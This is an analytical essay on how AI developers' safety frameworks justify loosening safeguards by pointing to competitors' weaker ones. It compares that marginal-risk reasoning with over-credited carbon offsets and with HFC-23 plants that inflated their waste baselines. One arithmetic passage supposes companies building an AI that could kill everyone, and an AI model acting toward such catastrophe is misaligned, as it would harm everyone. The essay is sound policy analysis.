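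Anthropic had broadened its clause. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024 it could loosen them if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small, and promised to press the US government to regulate.

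Google DeepMind moved partly in the other direction in September 2025, when it deleted a line from its safety framework under which its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. But it could still relax its security if a similar model was already available with weaker protection, or if it judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) lowered the company's score for defining how much risk it tolerates, partly because the new version of the framework let it justify deployment by comparison with competitors.

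Meta's test is the most permissive if read literally. A model meets the critical threshold only if the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies have published equally capable models, and a terrorist could use either one for an attack. The attack would still be possible if one of the models did not exist, so neither meets the threshold, even though the attack requires at least one of them. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice. Amazon's wording is also vague, because "existing tools" might or might not include other companies' models.

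Williams and colleagues doubt that a company could use such clauses reliably. It would have to establish that the other model is dangerous, that its safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would leave the total risk about the same. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company would know far less about a competitor's model, including any safeguards that testing doesn't reveal. The total risk would stay the same only if other conditions also held, such as attackers knowing about the other model and being able to switch to it easily.

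The European Union has not settled whether such comparisons are acceptable. According to Williams and colleagues, its code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let a company compare its model with open ones when deciding how well to secure it, but is less clear about whether the company can do so for other safety measures.

### What changed in 2026

OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework in September 2026. In *Path to Astra*, it used the framework to designate Astra as its first model with Critical capability in cybersecurity, which triggered stronger safeguards. The framework may soon change, as Constantin (2026) reported in August that a revision was under way, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

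Anthropic made a bigger change when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It has amended the policy several times since. Before the rewrite, it had committed to safeguards that would bring its own models' absolute risk down to acceptable levels, subject to the clause on competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

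Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic used to plan strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors had weaker ones. Its plans now allow for careless competitors from the outset, by starting from a lower level and going further only if competitors do or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, but dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable. It also made protecting model weights against theft by governments a recommendation for the industry.

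In return, Anthropic accepted duties not in the old clause. It must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if it thinks they add little to the risk from everyone's models. If the risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also publish how its models compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

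Anthropic now uses both kinds of baseline. To decide whether a model could help a team create new biological or chemical weapons, it asks whether the model could replace specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. Its example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best models of 2023, so a competitor's new release cannot make an Anthropic model look less dangerous on this test. Such a release can still influence Anthropic's decision to go ahead with a dangerous model.

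Williams and Freund at first disliked the revision but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic probably wouldn't have paused under the old policy, and that the escape clause would have tempted it to call an increase in risk small when it wasn't. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the disclosure.

A company can also loosen its policy without mentioning competitors. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in safety frameworks, compares successive versions line by line. One threshold originally covered a model that could be used, or had already been used, to substantially accelerate AI development. The later wording covers only a model that has already been used this way, so the company would cross the threshold only after the acceleration had begun.

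### The race to the bottom

Critics worry most about how companies will respond to one another. Suppose three companies have models with equally strict filters against requests for help with weapons. The first removes its filter because it is expensive and annoys customers. The second then removes its own, arguing that the filter no longer achieves much because attackers can use the first company's model. The third does the same, citing the other two. Each company may have judged the effect of its own decision correctly, but together they have left all three models without filters.

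Safeguards are expensive enough to tempt a developer to weaken them when a competitor's are weaker. Constantin put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Williams and colleagues wrote that, under competitive pressure, the least responsible company could set the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would slow the decline, but it still ties OpenAI's safeguards to that developer's. By contrast, the CDM had an option to measure an offset project against the top fifth of its category, so a project had to beat good performers to earn any credits.

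The decline could begin before anyone has released a dangerous model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies include the models they expect from competitors in the baseline, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Companies would then help cause the releases they had taken as given. Anthropic's definition has a similar weakness. Anthropic describes marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems pose relatively lower risks given those "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems. But whether those other risks are unavoidable depends partly on what companies like Anthropic do.

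A company can also influence its competitors for the better. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued for a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's good practices to win staff and customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in that practice. Amodei has a stake in this account, but the mechanism is plausible. If it works, the usual calculation of marginal risk also understates the good that a cautious company does, because it treats competitors' behaviour as fixed.

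### Whether marginal risk is an excuse

Some critics would stop judging AI releases by how much risk each one adds. They see this approach as a respectable version of the excuse that everyone else is doing it, which people rarely accept from someone who endangers lives. A laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic would not become acceptable because another laboratory was just as careless. Some courts already reject a similar defence when several employers have exposed the same worker to asbestos. These critics add that only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI, so each is responsible for a large part of the danger, and even a fifth of an intolerable risk is probably intolerable.

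One objection is that risk does not divide up like this. Suppose three companies each have an independent 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. The first to succeed determines what happens, and there is a 10% chance that it has made its system safe. The chance that at least one company succeeds is 99.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is about 89.3%. With only two companies, the figures are 96% and 86.4%. The third company therefore adds 2.9 percentage points, far less than a third of the total.

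The arithmetic is right, but it supports the critics at least as much as the companies. Each of the three can calculate that leaving would reduce the risk by only 2.9 points. Those reductions add up to less than nine points, yet if all three stopped together, the whole 89-point risk from them would disappear. Judging companies one at a time leaves about 80 points that none of them has to answer for.

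Another objection is that people who build advanced AI think they improve the odds of a good outcome, and seldom defend their work by saying it adds little risk. Amodei says Anthropic's strategy was meant to make the overall risk lower than it would be without the company. That is a claim of additionality like an offset seller's, and it needs the same kind of evidence.

The critics argue persuasively that low marginal risk shouldn't be enough to permit a release. Their case against measuring marginal risk is less persuasive, because someone deciding whether to publish a model still needs to know what difference publication would make.

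### Replies from defenders

Defenders of marginal risk have a practical reason to prefer it. Even Williams and colleagues, who criticise comparisons with competitors, accept that catastrophes are too rare and depend too much on circumstances for anyone to estimate their absolute probability well. Comparing two models is easier, but this reason supports comparison in general, including comparison with a pre-AI baseline. A developer could report how much more a new model helps attackers than 2023 technology did, and how much more it helps than the best rival does, without estimating the absolute risk. Chen and Alaga ask developers at least to state which baseline they use, and to prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

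The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all six companies in the table belonged, described two drawbacks of a fixed baseline in June 2025. The first is that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI, so the baseline gradually becomes outdated. That seems manageable, since analysts could update everything except the AI models. The second is that a fixed standard could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors take fewer precautions, and companies might be unable to sustain it without common rules. The Forum also recognised that the alternative allows small increases in risk to accumulate, which it calls "risk creep", and it did not choose between the two.

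The strongest reply builds on the concern about competitors: a company that holds back may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise called for companies to act collectively, and for governments to intervene, to pace AI development. If these arguments are right, the critics' complaint is really about the lack of regulation, which a single company cannot fix by choosing a different baseline.

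However, companies do sometimes act alone. On 30 November 2026, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei said the company's voluntary steps demonstrated principles that he wants written into law. It is too early to know whether competitors will follow. If they do, the pause will have reduced risk by more than a calculation that assumed competitors would not respond would have predicted.

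Defenders can also point out that other industries compare new systems with existing ones. A principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. An open model no more dangerous than its predecessors might seem to meet that standard.

But GAMAB is stricter than a limit on marginal risk, because it does not allow each new system to be a few per cent worse than the last. Operators also cannot choose the most dangerous rival as their standard. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut its precautions because a competitor had killed more passengers. A new train also usually replaces an old one, whereas earlier open models remain available after a new one is released.

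Some risk standards let a developer make one risk worse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a principle called "globally at least equivalent", under which an added risk may be acceptable if risk has been reduced by at least as much elsewhere. This works much like a carbon offset, and it would raise the same question of whether the reduction was real. The companies' clauses on competitors are more lenient because none requires a compensating reduction.

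## Whether the offset record shows a flaw that can be fixed

A regulator who distrusts developers' claims of low marginal risk could demand better evidence or stop accepting such claims. Regulators of offsets have faced the same choice for two decades, and people who know the market well still disagree. Some think that over-crediting results from how the market works and that no rule will stop it. Others think critics demand more proof from offsets than from any other government programme. Reformers want to keep credits but change the tests. To judge between these views, we need to know how bad the offset record is and which kinds of project are responsible.

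### How much over-crediting researchers have found

The broadest estimate comes from Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, the review behind the figure of less than 16% that Zero Carbon Analytics cites. They searched almost 65,000 papers for studies that compared credited projects with something credible, such as similar forest outside the project, households that had not received a new stove, or the same factory in periods when it could not earn credits. Fourteen studies, covering 2,346 projects, passed. For each project with usable figures, they calculated:

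*offset achievement ratio = real emission cuts ÷ credits issued*

They averaged these ratios within each type of project, giving more weight to projects with more credits, and applied the averages to the credits that the studies covered. About 812 million of the 972 million credits probably represented no real cut in emissions, which implies that slightly more than 16% were real. Avoided deforestation, wind power and changes in the management of existing forests accounted for most of the shortfall.

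The 972 million credits are 19% of those that the main international and independent schemes had issued, but they are not a random sample. Probst and colleagues found no suitable studies of credited projects in waste management or industrial manufacturing, and industrial manufacturing alone accounted for 24% of all credits issued. Their estimates for two industrial gases rest on only five projects. Where a study found no statistically significant cut, they counted the cut as zero, which may understate the share of credits that represent real cuts. But many of the studies ignored leakage, and the main cookstove study did not test additionality, so the true share could also be lower. The 16% figure therefore can't be applied to the whole market. Even if the true share in the sample were twice as high, though, about two thirds of the sampled credits would represent no real emissions cut.

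Cames, Harthan and colleagues (2016) had used a different method in *How additional is the Clean Development Mechanism?*, a study for the European Commission. They examined the CDM's rules and how projects had applied them, then judged how likely each type of project was to deliver cuts that were additional and not overestimated. They rated that likelihood low for 85% of projects and 73% of the credits that the scheme could supply from 2013 to 2020, and high for only 2% of projects and 7% of credits. These ratings are judgments, and a project rated low may still deserve some of its credits, so the study does not show what share of credits were false.

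| Type of project | Share of credits that were real, from Probst and colleagues | Judgement of Cames and colleagues on CDM projects |
|---|---|---|
| Wind power | No significant cut (China) | Unlikely to be additional |
| Management of existing forests | No significant cut (United States) | Not assessed |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Cuts probably well overestimated |
| Destroying SF₆, an industrial gas | 16% | Not assessed |
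| Avoided deforestation | 25% | Not assessed |
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerant | 68% | Likely to be additional unless policy already promotes or requires it |
| Capturing methane from landfills and coal mines | No suitable studies | Very likely to be additional |
| Hydropower | No suitable studies | Unlikely to be additional |

The rows may differ because some projects depend on credits more than others. A factory gains nothing by destroying HFC-23 unless the law requires it or someone pays, so credits probably did cause the destruction. A wind farm earns most of its money from electricity, and the income from credits is usually too small and unpredictable to determine whether anyone builds it.

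Some projects scored badly for other reasons. Certain gas plants produced more waste gas when they could earn credits for destroying it. Cookstove projects exaggerated how much people used the new stoves and how much wood this saved. The low scores therefore have several causes, some of which may be much easier to correct than others.

### Why the market rewards a generous count

A company that buys a weak carbon credit doesn't suffer for it the way a builder who buys weak steel ends up with a weak building. As Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025) point out in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, every credit counts as one tonne, however much its project actually cut emissions. For example, at invented prices, a company that wants to offset 1,000 tonnes could pay $20 a tonne to a landfill that captures methane, or $2 a tonne to a wind farm that would have been built anyway. Its climate report would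 look the same, and choosing the wind farm would save it $18,000.

Sellers therefore compete on price, and exaggerating the baseline is a cheap way to get more tonnes credited. The auditor usually works for the developer. The registry earns fees on the credits it issues and competes with other registries for developers' business. Seller, buyer, auditor and registry can all gain from a generous count without anyone committing fraud, while the people harmed have no part in the sale.

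Regulators also know less than the developer. They can measure a factory's emissions perfectly and still not know whether its owner would have bought the more efficient furnace without the credits, since that depends on the owner's private plans and finances. Romm and colleagues report that these problems have led many to conclude that over-crediting is intractable, and they themselves conclude this about most popular types of project.

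The history of reform supports them. The CDM had stricter oversight than any other offset programme of its time. California then designed a programme to avoid the CDM's failings, but researchers found large-scale over-crediting there too. In 2019 Verra and Gold Standard, the two largest certifiers, stopped accepting new grid-connected renewable projects in most places, but another certifier, the Global Carbon Council, went on approving them. Demand for poor credits also persisted. The 20 companies that used the most credits from the largest registries between 2020 and 2023 got 87% of them from types of project with a higher risk of over-crediting.

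IETA (2017), a trade association for emissions trading, replied to Cames and colleagues that the CDM's benefits had far outweighed its shortcomings and that it had steadily improved with experience. The claim of steady improvement is hard to accept, because Cames and colleagues had found that the scheme's overall performance declined as more projects of doubtful additionality joined.

However, buyers sometimes care about quality. Sales in the voluntary market fell from $2.1 billion in 2021 to $723 million in 2023, after researchers and journalists exposed many worthless credits. So far, public embarrassment seems to have led companies mostly to buy fewer credits rather than better ones.

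Romm and colleagues also make exceptions for well-run landfill projects and some cookstove projects. They think these could earn credits honestly, even though their review cites evidence that cookstove projects have claimed more than nine times as many credits as they should have. Their reason is that a meter can record how much fuel a household burns. Probst and colleagues likewise found the lowest risk of over-crediting in a cookstove method that meters fuel use directly. Forest projects can't be metered this way, because their credits depend on whether a landowner would have felled the trees.

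Romm and colleagues would keep the funding for forest, renewable energy and soil carbon projects but stop counting it as an offset. A company could pay to protect a forest and say it had contributed to climate protection, but it could not subtract the estimated emissions reduction from its own emissions. If the estimate were inflated, the company would waste some of its money but could not use the estimate to excuse any pollution.

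### The comparison with subsidies

In 2024 two law professors, Salzman and Weisbach, argued in *The Additionality Double Standard* that the problem critics had found in offsets is common to all subsidies, which pay some people for what they would have done anyway. The United States gives tax credits to developers who build housing for poor tenants, and these credits have helped finance about 3 million homes since 1986. Developers would have built some of those homes without the credits, but they don't have to prove that any particular building is additional. Medicare, which costs about $1.2 trillion a year, covers many older people who could have bought their own insurance.

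Few people call these programmes fraudulent. Economists may say that a subsidy gives someone a windfall or that it is poorly targeted, which sounds much less serious than saying that an offset is fake. Governments have also learned to manage the problem, usually without investigating each case. Salzman and Weisbach describe six approaches:

| Approach | Example from subsidies | What it would mean for offsets |
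|---|---|---|
| Accept the waste | A 1962 tax credit for business investment, which paid for much ordinary investment | Issue credits without testing additionality |
| Treat broad payments as an advantage | Social Security, which keeps wide support by paying rich and poor alike | Welcome credits for things that would have happened anyway |
| Use a rough proxy for need | Medicaid, which limits health cover by income | Credit forest protection only in regions with a serious risk of deforestation |
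| Apply a ratio | Wetland rules that may require a developer to restore two or three acres for each acre filled | Require two tonnes of claimed cuts for each credit |
| Enlarge the programme | Funding extra vehicle chargers because companies would have installed some anyway | Have a company aim for emissions below zero |
| Demand proof in each case | Unemployment insurance, which requires people to look for work | Continue with the present system |

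The investment tax credit shows why governments often give up on precise tests. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed to reward only investment above a company's past average, which would have excluded much of what companies were going to invest anyway. Policymakers decided that even this simple test would add more complexity than its savings justified.

Salzman and Weisbach think offset failures look worse than failures of other subsidies mainly because of how people frame them. Critics see the buyer of an offset as a polluter who has promised to make amends, so they treat a false credit as a broken promise but a wasted housing subsidy as merely inefficient. Salzman and Weisbach argue that these framings could be swapped, because a government can promise a fixed number of homes and an offset payment can be described as help for a useful project.

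Their own example of a cap on emissions shows a difference that doesn't depend on framing. Suppose a law limits a group of factories to 100 tonnes, and one of them pays a landowner for a cut of 5 tonnes elsewhere. The factories may now emit 105 tonnes. If the landowner would have made the cut anyway, total emissions are 5 tonnes higher than if the law had not allowed offsets. A housing credit for a building that would have gone up anyway leaves the number of homes unchanged. The money could have housed someone else, which is a loss, but the credit doesn't give anyone permission to demolish a home.

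Salzman and Weisbach try to close this gap with the example of a developer who gentrifies a poor neighbourhood and claims to have made up for the lost cheap housing with subsidised units that would have existed anyway. The example is fair, but it works only because the developer uses the subsidised units to excuse some harm, which makes the subsidy an offset.

Salzman and Weisbach also concede that offsets need more protection than most subsidies because so many worthless credits could be sold. Few developers would build cheap housing without help, so a loose test subsidizes few buildings that don't need the money. But almost every forest and farm on earth already stores carbon, and any of their owners could ask for credits for it. Salzman and Weisbach therefore reject the table's first two approaches for offsets and put most of their hope in better proxies. Their argument gives good reason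 to tolerate some error in any test of additionality, but not as much as Probst and colleagues found.

Kannegieter and Medlock (2026), in *Additionality constrains investment in carbon sequestration*, go further and examine what would happen if payments for storing carbon in soil no longer required additionality. Such payments could work as a subsidy. But if buyers could use the stored carbon to justify their own emissions, dropping the requirement would repeat the error in the cap example.

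### Simpler tests and stricter labels

Better arithmetic would fix some faults in the present system. Badgley and Chay (2026) studied projects that earn credits by capturing methane from pig manure, and found that few of them count what farms save by buying less energy. With those savings included, 31% of the projects were non-additional. A certifier could correct this by adding a line for energy savings to its form.

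Under a more radical reform, regulators would no longer judge whether each project is additional. *An alternative way to mitigate non-additionality risks of carbon offsets* (Ruan, Fankhauser and colleagues, 2025) proposes lists of eligible projects for each country and technology. Every project on a list would qualify automatically but would receive only part of the credits it claims. If regulators thought half the wind farms in a country were additional, each wind farm might get half the credits it claimed. Regulators would update the lists and rates as costs and laws changed.

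Ruan and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested the idea in a simulation based on 1,614 Chinese wind projects from the CDM. A project counted as additional if its yearly return was below 8%, the minimum investors required, without income from credits and above 8% with it. Developers could understate their returns to make projects look additional. The researchers assumed that half the projects were additional and that regulators under the present system were lenient, since the CDM had accepted 94% of the Chinese wind projects that applied. Compared with that system, giving every project half its credits produced about 10,000 more tonnes of real cuts per project each year, while the value of credits traded fell by about $486,000. The present system did better only when its regulators were accurate and unbiased and the new crediting rate was far from the true share of additional projects.

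This result is promising, but it assumes that half the projects were additional. Probst and colleagues put the real share for Chinese wind farms at zero, because the study they relied on had found no significant evidence that farms with CDM support were less profitable than those without it. If they are right, a crediting rate of one half would halve the number of credits, but all of them would still be false. Setting the rate requires the same knowledge that regulators lacked when judging projects individually, although an average for a whole industry is probably easier to estimate than one owner's intentions.

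Partial crediting can also drive away additional projects. Imagine ten projects that each claim 100 tonnes, of which five are additional. With full credits, the scheme issues 1,000 credits for 500 tonnes of real cuts. At half credit, it issues 500, which matches the real cuts if every project stays. But suppose three of the additional projects needed the full payment and drop out, while all five that would have gone ahead anyway stay. The scheme then issues 350 credits for 200 tonnes of real cuts. The gap is much smaller than under full crediting, but if buyers use every credit to emit a tonne they would otherwise have avoided, emissions are still 150 tonnes higher than with no offsets. Ruan and colleagues allow in their simulation for some additional projects becoming unattractive.

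Ruan and colleagues treat the 94% acceptance rate for Chinese wind farms as a warning sign, but later propose higher crediting rates where regulators have accepted a larger share of projects. That proposal could bring back the old leniency, because acceptance rates may reflect the regulator more than the projects. They report that Brazilian biomass projects had a 26% acceptance rate under the CDM and 90% in the voluntary market.

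The voluntary market has tried to restore trust with a label. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, which sets standards for credits, published principles in 2023 for telling good credits from bad, and began to approve or reject the methods that certifiers use to calculate them. A label could weaken the incentive to buy the cheapest credit, since customers and journalists could see which companies had bought approved ones. But in November 2024 two members of the council's expert panel, one of them its former co-chair, resigned because the council had endorsed forestry methods that they thought did too little to prevent over-crediting. Romm and colleagues see the label as an attempt by industry groups to raise quality without shutting out established firms, which would put it under some of the same pressure as the credits.

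Approving a method also doesn't establish that a particular project achieved what it claims. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, found that most of the forest projects they reviewed had reduced deforestation, but that together they had claimed 10.7 times as much as independent estimates justified. The University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests* attributes much of the excess to nine projects that issued large numbers of credits. Swinfield and colleagues consider stricter methods and independent assessors essential but insufficient. They would issue credits only after someone had compared the forest with a credible estimate of what would have happened without the project. Developers would have to wait for their money, which would be hardest on those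 who needed it to start.

Overall, the evidence supports the pessimists on wind farms and much of the forest market, and the reformers on projects that have no other income or whose main errors can be measured. TUM (2024) quotes Toetzke, one of the researchers behind the 16% estimate, as suggesting that only projects that are hard to finance any other way should receive credits. That would make the market much smaller and raise prices.

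### Which view applies to open weights

None of these writers on offsets discusses AI, but a claim of low marginal risk seems closer to an offset than to a subsidy, because people use it to justify an act that could do harm. If a developer releases a model's weights because it wrongly believes attackers already have an equivalent, attackers gain something they would not have had, and the world is worse off than if nobody had accepted such claims. Governments can tolerate much waste in Medicare, but it would be reckless to accept a similar share of false claims about models that might help someone cause a pandemic.

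The pessimists' account of incentives applies only partly to open-weight releases. No registry earns a fee for each claim of low marginal risk, so the pressure to produce poorly supported claims in bulk is missing. But the developer still gains if people believe the claim, its users gain a free model, and the people an attacker might harm have little say. The developer also often decides for itself whether the claim is good enough, whereas even the weakest offset scheme has a registry.

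Salzman and Weisbach's point about the supply of false claims applies here. Most models that universities and small companies publish are much weaker than the best ones already available for download, so nearly all claims that such releases add little risk would be true. A rough comparison of capabilities could therefore serve as a proxy, much as an income limit does for Medicaid. Tse and colleagues' lighter requirements for models well below the frontier work in roughly this way, although they compare a release with the best closed models. A rough proxy would be much less safe for the most capable open releases, because nobody knows what share of those claims is true.

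Partial crediting does not transfer well to open-weight releases. A developer who is only half sure that a release adds little risk can't publish the model with only half its risk. Mistakes about catastrophes also don't average out the way mistakes about tonnes of carbon can.

The distinction between cookstoves and forests may be more useful. Researchers can test whether a new model helps with a dangerous task more than an existing one does, and better tests can correct an error, just as a fuel meter can correct an estimate of how much fuel a cookstove uses. Whether another company would have published an equivalent model six months later is more like the question of what a landowner would have done with a forest without offset payments.

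## Whether the claimant can shape the baseline

A meter that records how much fuel a household burns makes a cookstove project's claims more reliable, partly because the household, rather than the seller of the credits, controls how much is burned. Chemical factories that earned credits for destroying a waste gas also had meters, but they could earn more by producing more of the gas. Developers of open-weight models can't inflate the baseline this way, but they choose what to compare a release with and how to run the comparison, and those choices can change the result just as much.

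### How a factory could profit from its waste

HCFC-22 is a refrigerant and a raw material for plastics. Producing it always yields some HFC-23, a gas that the CDM's rules treated as 11,700 times as potent as carbon dioxide. Factories in developing countries generally vented this gas into the air. Under the CDM, they could install an incinerator, destroy almost all of the gas and receive 11,700 credits for each tonne destroyed.

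Destroying the gas was extremely profitable. It cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credit prices peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. The scheme's technical advisers, the CDM Methodologies Panel, reported in *Note on AM0001* (2010) that these projects had received 52% of all credits issued by then, and that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant.

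The amount of waste depends partly on how the operator runs the plant. It usually falls between 1.4 and 4 tonnes for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant. If the scheme credits all of it, then:

*credits = tonnes of refrigerant × waste rate × 11,700*

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year. It could run at a waste rate of 1.5%, but the scheme will credit any rate up to 3%.

| | Waste rate of 1.5% | Waste rate of 3% |
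|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced and destroyed | 150 tonnes | 300 tonnes |
| Credits if the scheme counts waste up to 3% | 1,755,000 | 3,510,000 |
| Credits if the scheme counts waste up to 1% | 1,170,000 | 1,170,000 |

With the 3% limit, running the plant badly earns about 1.76 million extra credits. At a hypothetical price of €10 each, they would bring in €17.6 million, while destroying the extra gas would cost less than €1.8 million. The incinerator keeps the extra gas out of the air, so the harm comes only when buyers use the extra credits to cover their own emissions.

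These projects could therefore be additional and still receive too many credits, because some of the gas they incinerated might never have existed without the payments.

### What the plants did when the credits stopped

The CDM's officials had foreseen the problem and set two limits. A plant could earn credits on no more refrigerant than it had made in its best year from 2000 to 2004. The credited waste rate could not exceed 3% or the plant's lowest annual rate in those years, whichever was lower. Plants that had operated for less than three of those years could not take part.

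The limits relied on records that some operators could still influence. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, point out that HFC-23 crediting was first announced in 2003, while the baseline years ran through 2004. A manager who heard the news had a year or more to raise the plant's future allowance by producing extra refrigerant or waste. The paper cites work by Michael Wara that found evidence of plants doing this.

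Once crediting began, plants treated the limits as targets. For *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (2010), the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, then called CDM Watch, analysed 163 monitoring reports from these projects. Before the scheme, waste rates ranged from 1.64% to 5.44% and often varied considerably from year to year. Under the scheme, most plants ran at or just above the highest rate that earned credits. One plant's rate started below its limit, then rose above it and stayed there in every later report.

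Plants also adjusted their output to the crediting rules. The Methodologies Panel found that twelve plants stopped making refrigerant when they reached their production limit. Carbon Market Watch describes one plant that had been making 15 to 20 tonnes a day before it shut down in April 2008. It started again on 1 May, the first day of its next crediting year.

The best evidence comes from two plants that used up their allowance early and kept producing. For a few months they could earn nothing from HFC-23. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* (Schneider, 2011) found that plants produced significantly less of the gas in such periods. At the Changshu Haike plant in China, the waste rate averaged 1.1% over five months, with refrigerant output normal for the plant. Its lowest annual rate before the scheme had been 1.64%. If the rate would also have been 1.1% without the credits, about a third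 of the credits the plant earned at 1.64% were false.

Two plants over a few months are a small sample, and waste rates also vary for innocent reasons. The panel mentioned the catalyst's age and how hard the plant is running. But it noted that plants normally want less waste, because HFC-23 carries away fluorine they have paid for. That makes it harder to find an innocent explanation for why so many plants settled just above their limits.

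Munnings and colleagues accept that operators manipulated their baselines but doubt that the scheme issued too many credits overall. The limits also left some real cuts uncredited, since demand for the refrigerant was growing and the baselines stayed fixed. The researchers projected what twelve plants would have emitted without the scheme:

| Assumed emissions without the scheme | Credited but not real (tonnes of HFC-23) | Real but not credited (tonnes of HFC-23) |
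|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 |

They prefer the intermediate row, where the two errors cancel almost exactly. But that row depends on an industry expert's judgement that a plant's emissions would have grown by 4.6% a year until 2008 and then levelled off. Changshu Haike's 1.1% suggests at least some plants would have become cleaner instead. Even if the totals did balance, each operator could still earn more by making more waste, up to its limits.

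### Russian plants without limits

The limits disappeared for some Russian plants in Joint Implementation, another Kyoto offset scheme. Its host countries had their own emissions targets and mostly approved the credits themselves. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) describes projects at these plants that destroyed HFC-23 and SF₆, an even more potent gas.

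Two of the projects started with the CDM's limits but dropped them in June 2011, backdating the change to January 2010. At about the same time, waste production jumped to unprecedented levels at both projects and stayed high. A third project never had limits, and its waste also rose well above historical levels once the project began. Most of the increase came from higher waste rates, not from making more of the main product. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) reports that one plant's SF₆ waste rate rose from 2% to 16.9%.

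Kollmuss and colleagues estimate that 28 to 33 million of the credits, or 66–79% of those issued for the periods without limits, were excess. This is much stronger evidence than the Chinese data, because every plant changed its behaviour when the rules changed.

The two older projects also revised their accounts of the past. According to their original documents, the plants had already destroyed some HFC-23 before the scheme and had to obey emission limits, but according to the revised documents, they had destroyed none and no limits applied. Both revisions raised the baseline without any physical change at the plants. A developer assessing an open-weight release can similarly make the alternative look more dangerous by describing it differently.

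### A benchmark that operators could not move

The CDM fixed this by no longer basing the waste rate on each plant's own history. Carbon Market Watch proposed crediting waste at only 0.2% of refrigerant output. *Approaches for AM0001*, a 2011 note by the Methodologies Panel, recommended 1%, and the next version of the method adopted that rate. It was just below the 1.1% at Changshu Haike, the lowest rate Carbon Market Watch had found. Under this rule, a plant earns the same credits at 1.5% waste as at 3%, as the last row of the factory table shows, so extra waste only costs it money. At 1.5%, the plant also destroys gas equivalent to 585,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide for which nobody receives a credit.

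Such a strict benchmark was practical because the projects were so profitable. Carbon Market Watch calculated that even with a 0.2% benchmark, a factory that already owned an incinerator would profit from running it if credits sold for only $1.

Even with the benchmark, an operator could make refrigerant that nobody needed in order to earn credits on the waste. CDM Watch (2011) therefore also wanted to base the production limit on a plant's average past output rather than its maximum.

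The panel also had to close a new loophole in its own proposal. It wanted to let a plant use a higher rate of 1.2% if the plant also destroyed enough HFC-23 from production lines that could not earn credits to at least match the extra credits. In one of the panel's examples, the higher rate would bring a plant 702,000 extra credits, but its uncredited line produced HFC-23 equivalent to only 468,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The operator could qualify by raising that line's waste rate from 2% to 3%. The panel therefore required the uncredited lines to be large enough that no operator would need to raise the waste rate to qualify.

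Rather than rely on the repair, the European Union banned HFC-23 credits from its emissions trading system from 1 January 2013, under *Commission Regulation (EU) No. 550/2011*. IISD reports that credits from existing projects were accepted until 30 April. The ban ended the main demand for padded credits, but it also weakened the plants' incentive to run their incinerators. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the plants could emit about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year if they left the scheme and went back to venting.

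### Five choices open to a developer

An AI developer can't produce extra risk in a rival's model the way an operator could produce extra gas. It can raise the baseline for later releases with its own earlier ones, but within a single assessment its influence comes from deciding how to make the comparison. At least five decisions matter:

- which other models to include
- whether to count closed models as well as open ones
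- how hard to push each model towards its most dangerous performance
- which tests to use, and how to add up the results
- on what date to make the comparison.

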